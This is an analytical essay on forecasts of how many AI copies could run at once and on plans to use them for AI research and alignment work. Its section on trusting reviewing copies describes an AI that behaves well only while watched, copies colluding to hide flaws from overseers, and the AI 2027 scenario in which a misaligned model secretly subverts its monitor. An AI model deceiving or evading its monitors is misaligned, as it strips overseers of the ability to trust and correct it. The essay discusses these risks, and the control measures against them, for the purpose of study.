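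In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky said that one could make the whole case for extreme concern about AI while assuming it would never be smarter than a human. The AIs would be as capable as the most capable people, and there would be a great many of them. Wiblin said that people trying to raise the alarm, himself included, had hardly made this "sheer numbers argument" and had talked mostly about superintelligence. Karnofsky agreed that a second advanced species with different values was frightening enough, though he did not dismiss the worry about superintelligence.

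He was more careful about coordination than he had been in 2022, saying that near-human AIs with aims of their own might not coordinate very well and might end up cooperating with humans for lack of a better option. He also told a story with a happy ending, in which the first "human levelish" systems are too weak to take over. Their developers put huge numbers of them to work on making later systems safe, and within a few months they do what would have taken people thousands of years. The world then contains more safe AIs than dangerous ones, and the safe ones help to keep the others in check. This story is compatible with his earlier claim that several hundred million human-level copies could defeat everybody, because that claim assumed the copies were hostile and united, and without that assumption the same large numbers can protect people.

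Karnofsky said his concern depended on the speed of change. If AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, another at about human ability and a third slightly above it, he would not be very worried, because people would have time to adapt. He feared a feedback loop. In its simplest form, AIs make AIs twice as efficient, so there are twice as many of them, and if that is enough to double efficiency again, nobody can say where the process stops. He said human researchers had already shown that large efficiency gains were possible, since systems needed something like 15 to 18 times less computing power for the same performance than they had some years earlier, perhaps a decade.

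In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris paraphrased his view with much larger numbers than he had used in 2022. They wrote that human-level machines could be enormously influential if the world's hardware could run "tens or hundreds of billions of them", which would make AIs a majority of the global population or at least of global thought. These figures refer to all the hardware in the world after a period of growth, whereas the 300 million was based on one developer's training compute. The gap is smaller than it looks, because another fifteenfold to eighteenfold gain in efficiency would turn 300 million copies into about 5 billion on the same chips. Ten billion copies would then require twice as many chips, and 100 billion would require twenty times as many.

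## Copies as researchers: forecasts and laboratory plans from 2023

The copies in the takeover essays of 2022 did research, but they also traded, ran factories and earned money for their owners. From 2023, several forecasters and OpenAI described copies primarily as researchers, and put AI research ahead of any other kind.

In a May 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained why AI companies would use copies on their own work first. A company can use copies on its own code before they are polished enough to sell, and it faces little regulation in doing so. Its staff know their own work better than anyone else's, and much of that work is writing code, which is common in models' training data. Doubling the output of an engineer paid $500,000 a year is also worth far more to a company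 than doubling that of an ordinary office worker.

Forecasters concluded that copies doing AI research could start an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. People planning safety work concluded that the copies could find out how to keep powerful AI under control, a task that looked too big for the few humans then working on it. Both conclusions depend on having a great many copies that are good at research, which takes more ability than chatting with users.

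### Three hundred thousand copies of GPT-4

In the May 2023 interview, Davidson guessed that the chips that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could run "maybe a million" copies of it. He said he hadn't worked it out and the answer might be lower. By September he had a firmer figure, which he gave in Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). He said OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies in parallel if each wrote ten words a second. He added that the chips that trained GPT-5 would be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5, and the chips that trained GPT-6 would be able to run 30 million copies of GPT-6.

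He did not show his arithmetic, but the formula 3D ÷ (Tr) from the first section gives a similar result. Ten words are about 13 tokens. If GPT-4 learned from 10 trillion tokens, the round number Davidson used in May to explain how training works, and training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 260,000 copies. OpenAI has not published the actual figures, so this calculation supports only the order of magnitude of his estimate.

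Davidson noted that when developers use 100 times as much training compute, they typically make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much data. Model size cancels out of the formula, as the first section showed, but the amount of data doesn't, so the number of copies grows tenfold with each generation. The forecast for GPT-6 therefore assumes that OpenAI can keep finding ten times as much training data for each new model.

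Davidson used the example of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to prepare listeners for a later model that would be as good at AI research as the best people at the leading companies. Nobody thought the GPT-4 copies amounted to 300,000 researchers. By the time the later model existed, he told 80,000 Hours, a developer could run 100 million copies at once on its training chips. Those copies would look for ways to do the same work with less computation. He said threefold gains were routine at several levels of the software, so billions of copies might follow soon after.

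Davidson built an economic model to estimate how fast this would happen. It measures the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks (those a person could do remotely) and AI that could do all of them, weighting each task by what employers paid for it in 2020. The model's main quantity is "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson put its recent growth at about tenfold a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of roughly three and better chips and algorithms together contributing another factor of roughly three.

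Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 3,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes about three and a half years. But copies of the AI would shorten this by doing research. When AI can do half of the tasks in a research field, the humans move to the other half and progress roughly doubles; at 90 per cent, progress could be ten times faster. Davidson thought the move from a fifth of tasks to all of them was as likely to take less than three years as more. He expected AI to then go from human level to well beyond it in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed down.

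Much of this depends on the factor of 3,000, which Davidson acknowledged had little support. He drew partly on a comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human ones, and thought anything from 10 to a million was plausible. He also assumed that research speeds up in proportion to the share of tasks that AI takes over. That assumption fails if the remaining tasks involve waiting for something, such as an experiment on chips that are already busy.

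### 1.8 million years of work

In June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, instead started from then-current models and projected them forward to the end of the decade. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) measured the workforce in years of human labour, the same unit as the copy-year.

Steinhardt converted the compute used to train a model into years of human work. The compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 could have run the model to produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, so a person would need about 3,400 years to produce that many. For a model of 2030 he forecast 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. The figure is higher because training sets grow, which raises the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run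 the model. He believed that Cotra and Davidson had reached higher estimates mainly because they made less allowance for the world running out of text.

Steinhardt's median forecast for speed was five times the human rate. GPT-4 was producing 370 words a minute in April 2023, about as fast as a person thinks, and about 540 by early June. He wrote that copies working at five times human speed could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months.

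This last step assumes that training takes about ten weeks, a condition he doesn't spell out. A cluster needs as long to do that much work as it spent training the model, however fast each copy runs. If training takes ten weeks, the cluster can run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed. But elsewhere in the post he allows for training runs of up to 1.2 years. A cluster that took that long could run only 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed, and would need 1.2 years to finish the work.

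Steinhardt also calculated the tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed. By spreading one copy across more chips, a developer can replace k³ copies with a single copy that works k² times as fast, so total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy that works 25 times as fast as before, or 125 times as fast as a human. Hanson had imagined a better exchange for emulated brains, in which one worker sped up a thousandfold replaced a thousand workers.

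From this he concluded that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days. On a fixed set of chips, that number is too high by a factor of 25. Under his rule, chips that run 1.8 million copies could instead run only 14,400 very fast ones. These would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need the full 2.4 months to do 360,000. Each fast copy would still finish a person's day of work in about twelve minutes.

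The post also made an argument about learning, which Steinhardt credited to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Each copy can work out how its parameters should change in light of what it has just seen, and the developer can average the changes and apply them to every copy. Copies of one trained model already have the common format that Bostrom's first emulations would have lacked, because their parameters match one for one. A million copies would take in about 2,500 years of experience a day. That figure overstates how much they would learn, because a million conversations on the same day overlap a good deal. The copies also learn in parallel, so none can build on earlier days' learning as a person would over 2,500 years.

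Steinhardt did not predict an intelligence explosion. He expected the copies to be better than people at some things and worse at others, to need data from the outside world, and to go off track after several days' worth of human work. Because they would work at five times human speed, someone would have to correct them every few hours. He therefore expected the largest gains in fields where a computer can check the result, most clearly mathematics. He put the number of research mathematicians in the United States at about 3,000, and thought the copies could produce ten or more times the profession's yearly output every few days. In machine learning, he expected that people would still choose the experiments and judge the findings, and that a graduate student would have about as much help as a professor with several strong students has now.

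### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, made a much bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI that could do the job of an AI researcher by about 2027. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he says companies will then be able to run many millions of copies, equal to perhaps 100 million people, and soon afterwards to run them at more than ten times human speed.

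Aschenbrenner based his estimate on prices rather than training compute. He assumed a fleet of tens of millions of chips, each renting for about a dollar an hour. That money would buy about a trillion tokens an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4 prices. He put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet's output would equal that of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of about 100 million. The estimate assumes that an automated researcher will cost no more per token than GPT-4 did. He defended this assumption by noting that GPT-4 cost no more at its release than the much weaker GPT-3 had at its own.

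A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers at the time, so he was describing a workforce more than 100,000 times as large. He expected it to speed up progress only about tenfold. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, an improvement of half an order of magnitude, and the copies might deliver five orders of magnitude, or ten years' progress, in one year. He had already allowed for a great deal of waste, including queuing for chips and duplicated effort, so a critic has to argue that the allowance is too small.

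Aschenbrenner thanks Shulman and Karnofsky, among others, for formative discussions. He also cites Steinhardt's estimate of the rate at which copies can be traded for speed to suggest that the fleet of AI copies could become about a million researchers working 100 times as fast as people.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which tells the same story month by month. By March 2027 its fictional company, OpenBrain, is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. *AI 2027* equates them to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. In June OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The scenario itself puts the phrase in quotation marks, so it was knowingly borrowing from Amodei, who had coined it six months before *AI 2027* was published. By September there are 300,000 copies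 of Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so it does about a year of thinking every week.

The authors derived these counts from a forecast of how many chips a leading company would own and how it would divide them among running copies, training models and testing ideas. Agent-4's copies do an enormous amount of work but speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because their experiments have to wait for chips. Even so, the steps from an excellent programmer to an excellent researcher to superintelligence all fall within 2027, though the authors are very uncertain about the dates.

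One can put these estimates into a common unit, the number of people thinking at ordinary speed who would get through as much.

| Source | Copies | Speed of each | Equivalent number of people | Chips counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (Davidson, for GPT-4) | 300,000 | 10 words a second | about 470,000 | those that trained the model |
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 1.8 million | 5 times human | 9 million | those that trained the model, if training took 2.4 months |
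| Aschenbrenner, for about 2027 | many millions | about human at first | 100 million | half of a large fleet |
| *AI 2027*, for September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times human | 15 million | part of one company's stock |

The figure for GPT-4 uses Steinhardt's rate of human thought, 380 words a minute. Aschenbrenner's rate is only about a fifth of that, so he counts each chip as about five times as many people. At Steinhardt's rate, Aschenbrenner's 100 million would be about 20 million, and the three forecasts would be within a factor of about two of each other, closer than their headline numbers are. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because all three forecasts rely on similar guesses about the growth of AI computing, and their authors had read one another's work.

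The count of copies can also lose its meaning when people shorten it for a wider public. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* says that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running one, so vastly more copies could run in parallel. But that ratio depends on how long the model runs. Steinhardt estimates that the computing power used to train GPT-3 could have run it for 3,400 years at the pace of human thought.

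### When the loop feeds itself

Karnofsky's growth loop weakens if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, and Davidson conceded that good ideas become scarcer. He said the world's scientific workforce had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for 80 years, while technological progress had, if anything, slowed a little. But he replied that the workforce of copies would keep growing too.

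Davidson returned to the question in 2025 with Daniel Eth in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The report compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to produce that improvement. The ratio of the first rate to the second is r. If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

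Now let copies do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. Its duration, compared with that of the doubling before, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating until software reaches some limit. At r = 1, the pace is steady. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson found that software had probably been improving faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1, so the first systems able to do all of the work could produce far better ones within months, without new chips.

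The estimate of r comes from years when researchers also had more and more chips for running experiments. If the added chips caused some of the progress, copies on fixed hardware will do worse than the ratio suggests. The report treats the limit on experiments as one of two main obstacles, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. Forethought expects both to slow progress, though not necessarily enough to stop the acceleration.

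A companion work, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, looks beyond AI research. It says that the thinking done by AI models grows more than twentyfold each year, and that even at half the present rate of improvement, AI could overtake all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. It quotes Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" and predicts that such a country will drive a century's worth of technical progress in far less time. By 2025, forecasters were using his phrase as shorthand for a workforce whose size they had been estimating since 2023.

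### A million junior colleagues

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a more modest version to a business audience in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He described a software-engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would lack the biggest new ideas, need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He called it a fairly junior virtual coworker, then asked readers to imagine 1,000 or a million of them, and similar agents in every field of knowledge work.

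Altman's million is a round number that makes the scale vivid. He did not derive it from chips or training runs, and he drew no conclusion from it about AI improving itself. He based his case for rapid change on the price of using a given level of AI, which was falling about tenfold every 12 months. His million junior coworkers lack outstanding ability and need managers, whereas the geniuses Amodei had described four months earlier could work on their own for days or weeks. The two companies were selling similar products at the time, so the descriptions probably differ more because of tone and audience than because of technology.

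### The plan to put copies to work on safety

OpenAI had already announced a very different use for such a workforce, which was research on alignment, or how to make AI act as people intend. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

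Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it do most of the work on those problems, instead of having humans solve them directly. They would need to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, so they planned to have other AI systems help with the judging. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

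In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with AI more capable than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers added a method that encouraged it to keep its own answers when they conflicted with the labels. The result was encouraging, but the weak supervision did not bring out GPT-4's full ability. GPT-4 also had no reason to mislead its supervisor, whereas a misaligned AI working as a researcher might.

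The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received the 20 per cent. This counts against the plan's assumption that a company will give safety research a large share of its chips when other uses are more profitable, especially as automated researchers would need many more chips than the human team did. It doesn't refute the idea of an automated alignment researcher, which nobody had built.

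Aschenbrenner, who had worked on that team, reached both conclusions in *Situational Awareness*, which he dedicated to Sutskever. He warned that automated AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year, and he proposed using automated alignment research to keep up.

Karnofsky, who had told a hopeful story of this kind in 2023, wrote that a few months of human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work on safety. Four million copies working at human speed would do a million person-years of work in three months, and a workforce like the one in *AI 2027*, equivalent to 15 million people, would do nearly 4 million. In 2023, hundreds of people worked full time on alignment. If the copies were good at the work, what they did in three months would far exceed everything people had ever done on the subject.

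OpenAI later set target dates for an automated researcher, but no longer called it an "alignment" researcher. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at these goals. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities.

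The claim is about one worker's ability, and how much a large fleet of them speeds up research has to be measured separately. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a human to step in. Steinhardt had pictured the copies of 2030 in roughly this way, doing some days' worth of work before needing correction, though OpenAI got there four years sooner. An intern of this kind can do safety research or make the next model stronger, and the definition doesn't specify which.

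### Trusting the copies that do the checking

The forecasters and the planners were describing the same workforce. Copies good enough to solve alignment are also good enough to improve AI very quickly, and if they are misaligned, they are among the systems that alignment research was supposed to make safe. Davidson held both views. In the September interview for the Future of Life Institute, he said that the best time to use the labour of millions of copies is when AI is good at research but not yet able to escape human control. He wanted that period to last for many years, possibly decades, but his model suggested that by default it might last about one year.

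A short period is a problem because people will want to check the copies' work. Suppose that 1,000 experts spend 2.4 months reviewing the 1.8 million years of research in Steinhardt's forecast. That is 200 person-years of review, so each year of it has to cover 9,000 years of the copies' work. People will be able to read summaries and a few samples, but they will have to leave the rest to machines.

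Leike had set out the planners' answer to this before the Superalignment team existed. Judging research is usually much easier than producing it, just as people can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. Researchers can also start with systems too weak to do much harm, use them to help align slightly stronger ones, and repeat the process. At the start, the copies need only be good enough to produce work that survives checking, not perfectly aligned.

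The answer works best for research that fits Steinhardt's description of mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is valid. Some safety research can be checked in a similar way. For example, testers can plant lies and see whether a new detection method catches them. But the most important question is whether a particular model would behave differently once it had real power, and, as Cotra had pointed out, no one can test that safely. People would have to rely on arguments made by the copies.

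Those copies might also be playing Cotra's training game. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI rewarded for solving mathematics problems without hurting anyone. The AI comes to care only about correct answers, but it behaves well while somebody is watching.

Having more copies inspect the first one provides hardly any more evidence if the developer has no independent reason to trust them. If three human reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it one time in ten, and three copies acting to conceal the flaw will approve it every time.

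*AI 2027* tells a story in which this objection comes true. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for the research meant to make Agent-5 safe, and has the weaker Agent-3 monitor it. Agent-4 is misaligned, and it secretly subverts the oversight and prepares to shape Agent-5 to suit itself. The story is fiction, and its authors chose to make Agent-4 hostile, but it shows why the planners' sequence of slightly stronger systems offers no protection by itself, since one misaligned system can corrupt all the later ones.

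Kokotajlo made the point about independence more bluntly in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, he said, there are "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was talking about power, but a laboratory that uses a million copies to review one another faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since the copies amount to a single reviewer if they think and want alike.

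The copies can still be useful for safety work. A developer can have an older model review their work, on the grounds that it is too weak to plan a deception, though it will miss more as the gap between the models widens. The developer can also plant known flaws in the work and check whether a reviewing copy reports them. A copy trying to protect the others would then have to guess which flaws people already know about. Finally, the developer can insist on results that humans can reproduce, and ignore any argument whose only support is that many copies found it convincing. These checks all rely on something outside the untrusted copies, such as a trusted model, a planted answer or an experiment. The objection therefore still allows a good deal of automated safety research, and it applies most strongly to the final judgement that a system is safe to release.

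After reading a book about ants, Davidson also raised the possibility that a developer could split research among many limited AIs, each with a small task and little idea of the whole, so that none of them could plan an escape. An ant colony finds food and raises its young even though no ant understands what the colony is doing. He admitted that the comparison was tenuous. Dividing the work this way would also lose much of the appeal of copying a brilliant researcher, because someone has to understand how the pieces fit together.

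External checks take time, so Davidson's main recommendation was to go especially slowly around human level. Because a six-month lead could mean AI 10 or 100 times as capable, he said, each laboratory would need to be very confident that the others were slowing down too before it could do so itself. He suggested that the laboratories arrange to see, almost weekly, what the others were doing.

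## Amodei's 2024 essay: the country of geniuses as a source of benefit

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what a workforce of AI copies could do for people if everything went well. Forecasters had spent the previous year and a half estimating how fast such copies could improve AI itself. Amodei (2024) left that question to a footnote and asked how fast they could cure diseases. The essay, which takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan, covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and the future of work. Amodei coined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" before discussing these subjects, while defining the kind of AI he meant.

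### Why he wrote about benefits

Amodei was known for his warnings about AI, such as telling the US Senate in 2023 that it might help people carry out large biological attacks within two or three years. He began the essay by explaining why he and Anthropic had said little about AI's potential benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company, or like a prophet. He also disliked the science-fiction tone of the few people who did discuss good futures with AI, who talked of uploaded minds and space travel, because he thought it stopped others from taking the claims seriously.

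The worry about propaganda was reasonable. Four months earlier, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), Amodei had told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that training runs costing about $10 billion could begin in 2025. Anthropic had by then raised a little over $8 billion. A company that needs that much money benefits when investors believe its product will end cancer. This incentive is relevant when reading the essay, but it has no bearing on whether the argument about biology is correct.

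He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed something to hope for as well as something to fear. When the Norwegian interviewer suggested that he used to be "a bit more AI doomsday", he denied that his views had changed, saying he had always seen both risks and benefits and that both grow as the technology improves. In the essay he calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. On that view, describing the benefits is partly an argument for safety work, since it shows how much would be lost if that work failed.

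### The six properties

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He expected powerful AI to resemble the language models of 2024, though it might consist of several models working together. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. According to Fortune (2026), he said in January 2026 that it might be one or two years away.

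Four of the six properties describe what a single copy can do:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It orders materials and directs experiments with more skill than the most capable humans.
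- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

This standard is higher than the word "genius" suggests. A Nobel laureate in chemistry usually has no special talent for writing novels or software, but each copy would be outstanding at all three. Any copy could also do another's job, whereas in a country of human geniuses, chemists would need to explain things to programmers.

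The fifth property is that the resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei says the number of instances fits the cluster sizes people expected by about 2027, but he doesn't give the calculation. He bases the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips make them faster, and he says these effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

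One can check these figures with the formula from the first section. A page of 500 words is about 670 tokens, so a copy that writes it in 20 seconds produces about 33 tokens a second. If a developer trains a model on 95 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips can then run about a million copies at that pace. Three million copies would require training on nearly 300 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text. The developer could also reach three million by using more of the training compute to have the model practise solving problems, since a cluster big enough for that work can run more copies afterwards. "Millions" is therefore somewhat high, but within the factor-of-ten uncertainty of any such estimate.

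The model's speed advantage depends on which human activity it is compared with. Five hundred words in 20 seconds is 1,500 words a minute, about four times the rate Steinhardt used for human thought. Amodei gets a figure of 10 or 100 times human speed because he compares the model with people reading and writing, and a person may need ten minutes to type a page. His comparison is fairer for tasks that consist mostly of reading papers and writing code, but it probably overstates the advantage for hard thinking.

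Lockwood, who published annotated extracts from the essay, concluded from the fifth property that training the model must take a million times more resources than running one copy of it. Like the Future of Life Institute's ratio, that figure means little unless we know how long the copy runs.

The sixth property is coordination. The copies can act independently on unrelated tasks or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular jobs. Amodei says the copies can cooperate when somebody needs them to, but leaves open whether they would also cooperate on something nobody had asked for.

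He then summarizes all six as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," a phrase that appears only four times in a very long essay. Immediately after introducing it, he writes that "such an entity" could clearly solve very difficult problems very fast, but that it is hard to say how fast. He uses the phrase to explore that question, asking readers to assume the workforce exists and consider what would happen in the following five to ten years. He explicitly sets aside the debate over when or whether anyone will build it. The last time he uses the phrase, in the section on work, he treats the country as a stage that the world might reach and pass.

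### What more intelligence can and cannot speed up

Amodei rejects two simple views of how much a country of geniuses would speed up progress. The first is that the world would change within days or even seconds, because superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once. He replies that the geniuses would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social habits already limit progress so tightly that better minds would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He finds this view just as implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress,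 especially if they could run experiments as well as analyse results.

For a position between these extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring another achieves little. Economists call the extra output from one more pilot the marginal return to labour. He proposes that people ask about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

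A simple formula, which is not his, shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world and the rest goes on thinking. If copies do the thinking s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time and the copies think 100 times as fast, the project goes about nine times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise that to ten. If waiting takes up half the time, greater intelligence can at most double the pace, unless it also shortens the waiting.

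Amodei lists five things that might hold the copies back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists must often run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a vastly better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
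- Humans impose constraints. Clinical trials are a legal requirement, people are slow to change their habits, and governments are slower. Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws set limits on, for example, how much computation fits into a given space.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time, and treats only the physical laws as absolute. Researchers who lack data can design a better instrument, and those slowed by animal experiments can look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. The benefits of intelligence would therefore be relatively small at first and grow as researchers found ways around the obstacles.

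In a footnote, he applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen, and that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but that the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine because other things will be in short supply. This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's calculation that software progress might accelerate, since Amodei could accept an explosion in AI's abilities and still expect a cancer trial to take a year.

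### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's most detailed case is about biology. He studied physics and then neuroscience, and worked on protein measurement before he moved into AI. He knew that many biologists thought AI could analyse data for them but not produce more or better data. He answers that he means a virtual biologist, not a tool for analysis. It would design experiments, run them with robots or by directing people as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invent new methods.

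He starts by guessing that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are ways to measure or alter living things precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented and creative researchers.

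He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the length of the experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR as part of their immune system, but another 25 years passed before anyone realized it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and seemed unpromising at first, so he thinks ingenuity counts for more than money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, which would let many copies of the AI work on them in parallel.

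Amodei's argument from repeated success is weaker than he makes it sound, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory, better students and more money, which all make a second discovery more likely. The delay over CRISPR is better evidence. In Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, the transcript of an interview from early 2026, Amodei says the editing technique came about because a gene therapy researcher happened to attend a lecture on bacterial immunity. A million copies that had all read everything would not depend on that kind of chance. Still, connections look easier in hindsight, and nobody knows how many false ones the copies would have to test for each one that worked.

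He concludes from the tenfold rate that powerful AI would give us the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This calculation works only if the rest of biology speeds up as well. If major discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years produce about 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei addresses this by saying that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That seems plausible for laboratory science, which adopts new tools quickly, but less so for turning a discovery into a medicine.

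He also explains why he stops at ten. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both could mean progress at about 100 times the usual rate. Researchers need to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times, and each round takes a while however clever they are. Ten years allows time for those rounds, with the copies running an enormous number of projects in parallel, whereas in one year almost everything would have to work on the first attempt.

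Clinical trials are the obvious objection to Amodei's timeline, but he argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it helps. In a simple trial, the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. If better science produces drugs with large effects, trials could take about a year, which fits easily within his 5 to 10 years.

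Amodei writes that a compressed century might bring the prevention or cure of nearly all natural infectious disease, most cancer, genetic disease and Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he warns that the details will almost certainly be wrong. Some of these projections would require more than a century of ordinary progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and suggests reductions of 95 per cent or more. At 2 per cent a year, rates would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and would take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 per cent. He extrapolates lifespan from the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, but concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing is a different task.

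Amodei expects much the same methods to work on mental illness, but he is less confident outside medicine. He describes economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries as a "dream scenario", because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with clever ideas than diseases are. He sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours peace or democracy. He expects people to remain useful workers for some time after the country of geniuses arrives, but not in the long run, when he thinks the present economic system would stop making sense.

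### The same workforce with different motives

Amodei's copies closely resemble the ones that had frightened Karnofsky and Cotra two years earlier.

| | Karnofsky, 2022 | Cotra, 2022 | Amodei, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | several hundred million, for about a year | hundreds of thousands or millions | millions |
| Ability of each | like a highly paid professional | able to do everything a scientist or engineer does at a computer | beyond a Nobel laureate in most fields |
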